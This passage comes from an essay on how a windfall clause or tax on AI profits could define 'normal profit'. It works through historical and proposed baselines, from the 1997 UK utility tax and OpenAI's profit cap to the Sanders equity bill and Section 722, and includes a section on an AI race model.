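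The formula is mathematically equivalent to a tax on profit, although it is written as a tax on value. For a company with four full years of profit, it equals a charge of about 52% on each year's profit above one-ninth of the sale price. In effect, the British government allowed the buyers a return of 11.1% a year on what they paid and taxed the profit above that. The US Supreme Court relied on this equivalence in 2013, when it let an American company that had part-owned a British utility credit the tax against its American taxes.

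This method works for a company with no profits before its sale, as long as the government is willing to wait a few years, but the result depends on the company's valuation. At a valuation of $400 billion, the example developer's normal profit would be $44 billion and its excess $36 billion. At $1.4 trillion, the valuation Anthropic hoped for in 2026, its normal profit would be $156 billion and it would owe nothing. Because an earlier government had set the price of British utilities, ministers could say the companies had been underpriced. The price of AI shares, however, already includes the monopoly profits that buyers expect.

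### A margin on sales

In Pillar One, the OECD proposed letting the countries where customers live tax part of the profit of multinationals with more than €20 billion in revenue. The plan treated profit up to 10% of revenue as normal and let those countries tax a quarter of the rest. A windfall tax could use the same baseline, although Pillar One was meant to move taxing rights rather than add a tax, and it had not come into force when the United States withdrew its support in January 2025.

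The example developer has revenue of $240 billion, so its normal profit would be $24 billion and its excess $56 billion. Under Pillar One, customers' countries could have taxed $14 billion of that.

A profit margin doesn't account for how much capital a company uses. The developer's investors require a return of $40 billion, about 17% of its sales, so a baseline of 10% of sales counts $16 billion of that required return as excess. A reseller with almost no capital could earn a 9% margin purely through market power and owe nothing.

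Companies can also raise their baseline by adding revenue that earns no profit. If the developer bought $200 billion of another company's computing power and resold it at cost, its profit would not change, but its revenue would rise to $440 billion and its normal profit to $44 billion. Its excess profit would therefore fall to $36 billion. Drafters could exclude such sales, but many businesses resell things for legitimate reasons.

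Each dollar of revenue now exempts ten cents of profit, which has the welcome side effect of giving the developer a reason to sell slightly more than before. With a 50% charge, its most profitable price falls from $6 to about $5.91.

This rule puts new companies at no special disadvantage, since it uses only the current year's accounts. But they need to be able to carry forward their early losses, as Pillar One would have allowed.

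### A cap on what investors can earn

When OpenAI set up a for-profit partnership in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Anything more would go to the nonprofit that controlled the partnership. OpenAI negotiated the cap with each investor in advance, and expected later investors to accept lower caps because they would be taking less risk. A forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, notes that by 2021 Sam Altman, the chief executive, was describing the cap as "single digits now".

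When a cap is agreed in advance, nobody has to estimate how likely a company was to fail after it has already succeeded. OpenAI and its investors agreed on a reward for the risk before either knew the outcome. A new company also doesn't need a history of profits, because the cap is based on what its investors put in.

A multiple is an odd way to state a return, however, because it leaves out how long the investment took. An investor who gets back 100 times the original stake has earned about 58% a year if it took ten years, but about 26% a year if it took 20. O'Keefe and colleagues also worried about shareholders who could never receive another dividend. For those shareholders, the cap is a 100% charge on further profit, which fails O'Keefe and colleagues' criterion of incentive alignment.

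With a cap of 100 times their investment, the example developer's investors could take out $40 trillion before they reached it. They would reach a cap of two times their investment, or $800 billion, after ten years if the developer kept its capital intact and paid out $80 billion a year. By then they would have earned about 15% a year, and all later payouts would go to the nonprofit.

OpenAI gave up its cap before the nonprofit had received anything from it on this scale. The Economist reported in 2023 that a rule change would raise the 100-fold limit over time, and in October 2025 the company replaced its capped interests with ordinary shares. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, valued the nonprofit's stake at about $130 billion in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) and said it would get more shares if the company reached a certain valuation. He presented this as a way to give the nonprofit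 major resources before artificial general intelligence arrives. Maginative's *OpenAI Completes Restructuring* points out that investors' returns no longer have a limit.

In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that OpenAI's nonprofit had lost an enormous amount, because it used to be entitled to nearly all of the profit in the best outcomes and now owned about 26% of the company. He also doubted that it would ever get the extra shares.

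How much the nonprofit lost depends on how well OpenAI does. Suppose the old caps added up to $1 trillion, an invented figure, and leave out the extra shares and any dilution when the company issues new ones. If OpenAI pays out $1 trillion in total, the nonprofit gets $260 billion under the new arrangement and would have got nothing under the old one. If OpenAI pays out $5 trillion, the nonprofit gets $1.3 trillion instead of $4 trillion. The two arrangements give the nonprofit the same amount at about $1.35 trillion. So the nonprofit gave up most of an extreme windfall in exchange for a share of a moderate success. The windfall clause was designed for the extreme case, where the public would have done much better with the cap.

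Holding shares is also different from giving money away. At the end of 2025, the nonprofit's shares and rights to shares were worth about $167 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It made about $41 million in grants that year.

### Taking shares instead of profit

Public ownership can work without a baseline. Under Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, each large AI company would pay a 50% tax on its stock by issuing new shares. If a company had a billion shares, it would issue a billion more to the US government and receive nothing for them. A public fund would vote the shares and pay out 5% of its value each year. Sanders's office expects the first payments to exceed $1,000 per American, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign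 Wealth Fund*.

The bill would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI, whether or not it makes a profit. It covers data centers, chips and advanced robots as well as models, so it would also reach the suppliers that currently make most of the money. Companies with other businesses would have to split them off, so the government wouldn't have to divide shared costs between AI and everything else.

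A half share avoids nearly every measurement problem discussed so far, because nobody has to value research, pick a required return or imagine a rival. But it also takes half of the normal return. The government would receive $40 billion of the example developer's $80 billion, which happens to leave the $40 billion its investors required. If the developer had earned only $40 billion, it would have had no excess profit, but its investors would still have lost $20 billion to the government.

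The bill would discourage new investment, because new companies would also have to hand over half their shares once their sales passed $200 million. Their investors would put up all the money and receive half the profit, so a project would have to earn 20% to give them 10%. A 50% cash-flow tax with refunds doesn't have this effect, because the government also pays half the cost.

The bill would also tax later share issues by making a company give the government one new share for each one it sells or gives to its staff. Suppose a company wants to raise $10 billion for a data center that will be worth $15 billion. Private shareholders would provide the entire $10 billion but own only half of the $15 billion increase in the company's value, or $7.5 billion. They would refuse unless the data center was worth at least $20 billion. If the company borrowed the money instead, its shares would gain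 $5 billion in value and private shareholders would get half. So the bill would push AI companies towards debt, which is dangerous in an industry that may suffer a bust.

The $200 million threshold also creates a sudden jump in what a company owes. A company with $199 million in AI sales owes nothing, while one with $201 million owes a 50% stake in itself. The owners of a start-up worth $10 billion could lose $5 billion if it made one more large sale. The Windfall Function avoids such jumps by applying each rate only to the profit within its bracket, and a revised bill could avoid them by raising the government's share gradually.

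The government would share the losses if the companies' value fell, because it would own half of the shares. If the shares lost half of their value, the fund would shrink from its estimated $7 trillion to $3.5 trillion, and the yearly payments would fall with it. Sanders's office says that companies, not the government, would bear the losses, but this is true only in the sense that the government would not have put in any money.

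Another objection is that the government's roles conflict. Leddy, in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, quotes Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who warns that the government already buys from, taxes and investigates AI companies. A government that earns half of a monopolist's profit has less reason to encourage competition. The bill directs the fund's managers to promote fair competition and worker welfare as well as financial solvency, which helps in theory. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged that the bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress.

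The example developer's $80 billion profit fares very differently under these rules.

| Rule | Normal profit | Excess | A new company with no profit history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Function | $120bn | $0 | Pays nothing until its profit is enormous |
| Past profits plus 20% (EU, 2022) | $0 | $80bn | Has its whole profit counted as excess |
| One-ninth of sale price (UK, 1997) | $44bn | $36bn | Pays after a sale and several years of profit |
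| 10% of sales (Pillar One) | $24bn | $56bn | Is treated like any other company |
| 100 times investment (OpenAI, 2019) | $40tn in total | $0 | Is treated like any other company |
| Half of the shares (Sanders bill) | No baseline | Government gets $40bn | Pays once AI sales pass $200m, even at a loss |

### What a clause could do to a race

The size of the charge may also affect how carefully companies develop AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies this by adding a windfall clause to Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's 2016 model of an AI race.

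Each company in the model has a capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a company down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding a disaster that would leave every company with nothing. If there is no disaster, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 1 − *e*. The number *e*, called enmity, measures how bad losing is compared with a disaster.

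Suppose the companies know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by a margin of *D*. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to *s* − *D*. Winning that way is worth *s* − *D*, because that is the chance of surviving to enjoy it, while losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up holds back only if losing is worth at least as much, which requires

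*s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of *D*/*e* or 1, whichever is lower. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, its safety level is 0.4, so there is a 60% chance of disaster.

Suppose every company promises to donate half of the prize if it wins, and each values a donated dollar at 60 cents. Winning is then worth 0.8, with 0.5 from the half the winner keeps and 0.3 from the half it donates. Before the promise, losing was worth half as much as winning. A loser still gets half the value of what the winner keeps, or 0.25, but it values the donations as much as the winner does, at 0.3, so losing is now worth 0.55. The gap between winning and losing shrinks from 50% of the value of winning to about 31%. The runner-up has less reason to cut corners, and the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.2/0.3125, or 0.64.

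| Share of the prize that companies pledge | Chance of avoiding disaster | Leader's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 0.40 |
| 10% | 43% | 0.41 |
| 50% | 64% | 0.51 |
| 71% | 100% | 0.71 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.60 |

The leader does best by pledging 71% of the prize, the smallest share that makes disaster impossible. It is better off giving up most of the prize than risking the loss of everything.

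Companies may have to sign a clause before they know who is ahead, but Bova and colleagues found that it can still appeal to all of them. In their standard case, with two companies and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster without a clause is about 23%. Both companies would rather pledge the entire prize and remove that risk, provided they value a donated dollar at 60 cents or more. A clause becomes more attractive as the race gets more dangerous, for example because more companies join or their capabilities are closer together. Once companies learn who is ahead, they usually still prefer the clause to none, though the leader would like to weaken it.

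These results depend heavily on how much companies value the donations. If a donated dollar is worth nothing to them, a 50% pledge halves the value of both winning and losing. The gap between the two is still half the value of winning, and safety doesn't improve. Some founders might value a donated dollar at 60 cents, but it is hard to believe that ordinary shareholders would.

The model also assumes that there is one winner, that a disaster hurts all the companies equally, and that nobody can earn a windfall without risking a disaster. In the model, the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, and everyone then keeps the promise. If one company refused, perhaps one in a country where nobody could pressure it, the race would stay as dangerous as before.

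Bova and colleagues apply the pledge to the whole prize, so their model has no baseline. The Windfall Function exempts so much profit that the $5 trillion company gives away only about 10%. In the example above, that would raise the chance of avoiding disaster from 40% to 43%. A much lower threshold, or much higher rates, would improve safety more. But O'Keefe and colleagues expected companies to sign partly because the pledge would cost them so little, and a company that doesn't believe it is in a dangerous race has no reason to want a more expensive one.

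## Writing the baseline into a law or contract

The companies in that race agree on a pledge before any of them has won. A legislature can also set its baseline in advance, or it can wait until one company has the capability.

### Before or after somebody wins

While the race is still open, no company knows whether it will be the one to pay, so none can easily lobby for a baseline that suits its own accounts. But nobody knows yet how much the system will cost. Suppose drafters expect it to cost $200 billion and write a normal profit of $20 billion a year into the law. If it costs $400 billion, like the example developer's, an 80% charge on the other $60 billion of profit leaves investors $32 billion a year when they needed $40 billion. A rule that exempts 10% of whatever the company spent would have exempted the full $40 billion. Drafters who act early should therefore fix the method and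 fill in the amounts later.

Drafters who wait can see the costs, but they face a powerful company whose investors fear confiscation. If the example developer's investors had expected a one-in-four chance that a government would take the whole operating margin once the system worked, their expected return would have been three-quarters of $160 billion, or $120 billion, which is exactly what they needed. If they had expected a higher chance of confiscation, they would not have funded the system.

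American courts offer investors little protection against retroactive taxes. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that the Supreme Court has repeatedly upheld such federal taxes, which need only a rational basis. In October 1986, for example, Congress let estates deduct half the proceeds from selling shares to an employee stock ownership plan. The wording allowed any estate to buy shares and immediately resell them to a plan just for the deduction. Congress narrowed the rule the next year and applied the change to earlier sales, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1994. Congress was quickly correcting an expensive mistake, so the case doesn't prove that judges would accept any surprise tax on AI, but an investor would be unwise to rely on the courts to block one.

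Lusiani and Regmi prefer a permanent tax because companies can avoid a temporary one more easily.

A reasonable compromise is to choose the method now and record costs as they arise. Every developer could file audited accounts of its research spending each year, including spending on failed projects. The winner would then find it hard to falsely claim another $100 billion in past research spending, and the tax office would also know what the losers had spent.

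### Section 722

Under the United States' excess profits tax of the Second World War, a company could treat 95% of its average profit from 1936 to 1939 as normal. Some companies had unusually bad years in that period, and the tax rate on the excess eventually reached 95%, before a postwar refund. So Congress let these companies seek relief by arguing about what they would otherwise have earned, under section 722 of the tax code, which it greatly expanded in 1942.

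A company that qualified could replace its actual earnings in those years with hypothetical ones. The text of the law, quoted in *United States Rubber Co. v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*, required the company to establish two things:

1. Without relief, its tax would be "excessive and discriminatory".
2. A particular figure would be "a fair and just amount representing normal earnings".

The Senate Finance Committee's *Excess Profits Tax Act, 1950* (1950) sorted the claims into three classes. Some companies had suffered a misfortune in the base years, some had changed their business in a way that made it more profitable, and some had not existed in those years.

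Shoup's *The Concept of Excess Profits Under the Revenue Acts of 1940-42* collects the official examples. A whiskey distiller founded in 1935 had little to sell for most of the base years because its whiskey was still aging. A company that began delivering peanuts and potato chips in 1938 might count as having started in 1936. Another company opened in 1941 with a leased plant worth $1 million but only $40,000 of its own capital. An 8% return on that capital would have exempted only $3,200 of profit, so the company could claim hypothetical earnings from years before it existed. An AI developer that rents its computers is in a similar position because its own capital doesn't include the equipment it uses.

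Congress did not say how to calculate the hypothetical earnings. Shoup asked whether officials who projected an improved company back to 1936 should also allow for how its competitors would have responded. He also doubted that every misfortune was abnormal, since some industries regularly have price wars.

Companies were quick to try, and their lawyers hoped to recover almost half of an estimated $7 billion in tax, according to Time. Time also reported that the Bureau of Internal Revenue, which later became the IRS, issued a 210-page booklet to explain the rules. In 1946 the Bureau set up an Excess Profits Tax Council to decide the claims. By June 1951 the council had acted on 31,315 claims from 9,881 corporations, which had asked for $3.37 billion, according to the Bureau's *Annual Report of the Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (1952). These figures include claims that companies withdrew.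 The council then had 21 members and 58 accountants, lawyers and economists, as well as agents around the country.

Companies that disagreed with the council could go to the Tax Court. The IRS's *Report of Commissioner of Internal Revenue* for 1954 listed about 600 corporations still waiting there, with some $800 million at stake. About 200 others had closed their cases that year, mostly without a trial. By June 1957, according to the IRS, 239 cases worth $708 million remained. They averaged about $3 million each, compared with $1.2 million for the cases the court had closed in the previous year, so the largest claims seem to have taken longest.

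A successful claim could greatly reduce a company's tax bill. In one dispute that reached the U.S. Supreme Court, a normal income of $357,000 for Premier Oil replaced figures between $93,000 and $116,000. This cut the company's unpaid tax for one year from $190,785 to $366.52, though it still owed interest on the original amount. Northern Natural Gas waited until January 1962 for a refund on its taxes for 1943 to 1945, and more than a third of the $363,958 it received was interest (*Northern Natural Gas Company v. United States*). In *Overland Corporation v. Commissioner*, Judge Withey (1964) was still dealing with claims for 1942 to 1945 from the former Willys-Overland Motors.

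When Congress revived the tax for the Korean War, the Senate Finance Committee opposed another provision like section 722. It complained that each claim had been a research project, that the answers were largely subjective, and that the delays had hurt companies without the time or money to prove their case. It proposed formulas instead. A company with an abnormal year could multiply its assets by the average rate of return in its industry, which the Treasury would calculate from tax returns for 64 industry groups. The committee also dropped a wartime rule that let companies move some income from long research projects into other years, calling it "a potential loophole of major dimensions" because only official discretion could have limited it to deserving cases.

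The industry formula would not work if the industry had only one developer. The industry's average return would be the developer's own return, 20% in the example, so its normal profit would be $80 billion and its excess profit would be zero. The Treasury could put the developer in a broader group, such as software, but would then have to decide which companies it resembles.

Applying Section 722 was much easier than estimating a competitive price for a sole developer. Officials had the company's records, real competitors and a real period to examine, yet some claims still took about twenty years. If a clause requires a tribunal to imagine a competitive AI market, it should therefore at least specify the number of rivals, their costs and how they compete, so that the tribunal doesn't have to invent them.

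Shoup thought the high tax rate was partly to blame. Companies can tolerate rough rules at a moderate rate, but at 90% or more a bad rule may ruin them, so they need individual relief. If a law sets the example developer's baseline $20 billion too low, the developer pays an extra $18 billion a year at a 90% rate and $6 billion at 30%.

### Getting a company to reveal what it needs

In 1986 the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole showed how a regulator could learn a company's costs without a tribunal, by offering the company a menu of contracts.

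Suppose a charge will take everything a developer earns beyond the allowed cost of its system. The developer may be able to build the system for $300 billion or may need $400 billion, and only the developer knows which. If the government simply allows whatever it spends, a low-cost developer might waste $100 billion on comforts. Say its owners value each wasted dollar at 30 cents, so the waste is worth $30 billion to them. The government could instead offer a choice between two contracts:

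- **Fixed allowance:** $340 billion, whatever the developer spends.
- **Actual cost:** audited spending, up to $400 billion.

A low-cost developer chooses the fixed allowance because it keeps $40 billion, which is better than the $30 billion worth of comforts it would get under actual cost. A high-cost developer would lose $60 billion under the fixed allowance, so it chooses actual cost. Each developer's choice reveals whether its costs are low or high, but the government has to leave the low-cost developer some extra profit.

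To set the fixed allowance, the government needs a good estimate of the low cost. If the low cost is really $200 billion, the developer keeps $140 billion, even though an allowance slightly above $260 billion would have been enough. With several developers, the government could compare their costs or make them compete for the fixed contract, but a sole developer faces no such pressure. It may also hide its low costs if it expects the government to use its choice of contract to set a lower allowance next time.

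An auction can reveal the required return. Suppose a government has one site with enough electricity for a huge data center, and offers it to whichever company will accept the lowest return before a charge begins. Three companies need returns of 9%, 10% and 12%. The lowest bidder wins, but the government allows it the return in the second-lowest bid, which is 10%. Each company can safely bid what it needs, because its bid affects whether it wins but not the return it is allowed. On $400 billion of capital, the winner can earn $40 billion a year before the charge begins, though it needed only $36 billion.

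If only one company bids, it gets the maximum the government has set because there is no second bid. If that maximum is 20%, all of the example developer's $80 billion profit is exempt. A company that already has electricity may not bid at all, so the government must control something the company wants.

Michael Kremer proposed auctions in 1998 for a different purpose, to help governments buy patents and let everyone use the inventions. Companies would bid for a patent, and the government would usually pay the inventor a price based on the bids, plus a markup because inventions tend to be worth more to society than to their owners. In a few randomly chosen cases, it would sell the patent to the highest bidder instead, to give companies a reason to bid seriously.

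Subtracting the cost of the system from well-informed bids would give the example developer's $206.5 billion gain without anyone having to forecast profits for the tax office. But the bids would not show how likely the project was to fail.

The auction also needs several informed bidders. Outsiders who can't properly test a model will bid cautiously, since they are most likely to win when they have overestimated its value. If only one other company can judge the model, the developer could pay it to bid too high. Suppose the government sells one patent in ten to the highest bidder and buys the rest at the highest bid. On average, raising the bid by $100 billion would then cost the bidder $10 billion but bring the developer another $90 billion from the government. With many bidders, the government could base the price on a middle bid, which one false bid would hardly affect.

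### Terms the draft has to supply

Even a simple formula needs detailed drafting. A charge on the example developer's excess over a 10% return could use terms like these.

| Term | Possible rule | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | The group's worldwide operating profit from everything that uses the model, before income taxes | Paper losses and shared costs hide the profit |
| Capital account | Actual spending on research, training and data centers, written off over five years, with losses carried forward at the required return | Research disappears, or a buyer's price raises the baseline |
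| Required return | Average government bond rate over five years, plus 6 percentage points | A fixed rate becomes too low when interest rates rise |
| Review | Every five years, with changes only for new spending | Investors fear a new baseline after they have built |
| Data access | Auditors can see supplier contracts and computing records | The company alone knows its costs |
| Arbiter | A standing panel that applies the formula | A tribunal has to imagine a market |
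| Precedence | A stated order for calculating the tax and the clause | Two charges fall on the same profit |

A small difference in an index can be worth billions of dollars. If the average bond rate rises by one percentage point, the example developer's normal profit rises by $4 billion. A clause tied to gross world product must specify how to convert currencies, because world output is about $120 trillion at market exchange rates but well over $200 trillion after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries. A threshold of 1% could therefore be $1.2 trillion or more than $2 trillion. O'Keefe and colleagues call 1% only an indicative threshold, which is enough for a proposal, but a contract needs an exact one.

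A clause also needs someone to enforce it. In one proposed design, the company contracts with a distributor, the organization that receives the money and passes it on. If the company can influence the distributor, someone else should have the right to sue.

The definition of a company matters too. Shoup had the impression that many makers of women's clothing gave up their corporate status to escape the wartime tax, which applied only to corporations. Lusiani and Regmi would cover large partnerships and private companies as well.

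When the two sides disagree about a cost, the arbiter could ask each for a figure and choose one unchanged, as in American baseball salary disputes. This gives both sides a reason to propose moderate figures. The company should pay a provisional amount until the dispute is settled, and the draft should say who owes interest if that amount proves too high or too low.

### When a tax and a clause both apply

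Suppose the example developer has signed a clause that takes 50% of its excess profit, and a government then introduces a 50% windfall tax with the same baseline. The order of calculation determines how the $40 billion is divided.

| Rule | Government | Clause | Company keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore each payment when calculating the other | $20bn | $20bn | $0 |
| Deduct the tax before calculating the clause | $20bn | $10bn | $10bn |
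| Deduct the clause payment before calculating the tax | $10bn | $20bn | $10bn |
| Subtract the tax from what the clause requires | $20bn | $0 | $20bn |
| Subtract the clause payment from the tax | $0 | $20bn | $20bn |

Some clauses, like the one in the 2020 proposal, count profit before income taxes. If the windfall tax counts as an income tax, the company would owe $20 billion under such a clause no matter how much it paid the government. It would keep nothing above its normal return unless the tax law allowed a deduction.

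Subtracting the tax from the clause payment protects the company but tempts its home country to tax it. The legislature could introduce a 50% tax at no cost to the company, and money promised to people around the world would go to that country's treasury. Subtracting the clause payment from the tax avoids this, but only the legislature can agree to it. A clause meant to help other countries should probably deduct the tax from profit instead, so that it still pays out $10 billion.

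The order also mattered in the 1940s. Companies at first deducted their ordinary income tax before calculating the excess profits tax, and Congress reversed the order in 1941. Shoup thought the reversal explained a large part of the jump in revenue from $164 million to $1.6 billion in a year. A limit on the combined charge can protect companies whatever the order, and the 1950 bill limited income and excess profits taxes together to 60% of a corporation's income.

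### Testing a draft

Before choosing a rate, drafters should calculate the charge under several baselines. For the example developer, a 50% charge gives these results.

| Baseline | Excess | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| 10% return, research not counted as capital | $130bn | $65bn |
| Lowest price that covers all costs | $80bn | $40bn |
| 10% of sales | $56bn | $28bn |
| 10% return, research counted as capital | $40bn | $20bn |
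| 20% return, because one such project in four fails | $0 | $0 |

Drafters can discard some of these. For example, a legislature that wants to protect investment has no reason to ignore research spending. But it may not know whether the developer's chance of success was 75% or nearly 100%, so it should check how much a mistake would matter. The next table assumes that the government gives no refunds for failures.

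| Charge | Yearly payment | Lowest chance of success at which investors would go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of profit above $40bn | $32bn | 94% |
| 50% of profit above $40bn | $20bn | 86% |
| 25% of profit above $40bn | $10bn | 80% |
| 50% of profit above $60bn | $10bn | 80% |
| No charge | $0 | 75% |

With a 50% charge above $40 billion, for example, the developer keeps $140 billion of its operating margin. Investors need $120 billion on average, so the chance of success must be at least 120/140, or 86%.

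Halving the rate to 25% raises the same amount here as keeping it at 50% and exempting another $20 billion, but it raises less when profit is higher. On a profit of $200 billion, the 25% charge raises $40 billion, while the 50% charge with the larger exemption raises $70 billion. The larger exemption therefore suits a charge aimed at very large windfalls. The extra exemption should be a fixed amount, because raising the allowed return to 15% instead would encourage companies to inflate their capital.

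The choice of baseline also matters less as profit grows. At a profit of $80 billion, the excess is $40 billion or zero, depending on whether normal profit is $40 billion or $80 billion. At a profit of $800 billion, the excess is $760 billion or $720 billion. A legislature could charge a low rate on profit between the lowest and highest plausible baselines and a high rate on profit above that range. Charging 10% between $40 billion and $80 billion and 60% above that would take only $4 billion from the example developer. If its profit rose to $300 billion, it would owe $136 billion.

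A profit of $300 billion may still not be excessive if the project was unlikely to succeed. With the same costs and a one-in-four chance of success, investors would need a profit of $400 billion if the project succeeded. A legislature that wants companies to attempt such projects would have to set a higher profit threshold for the high rate or share the losses when projects fail.
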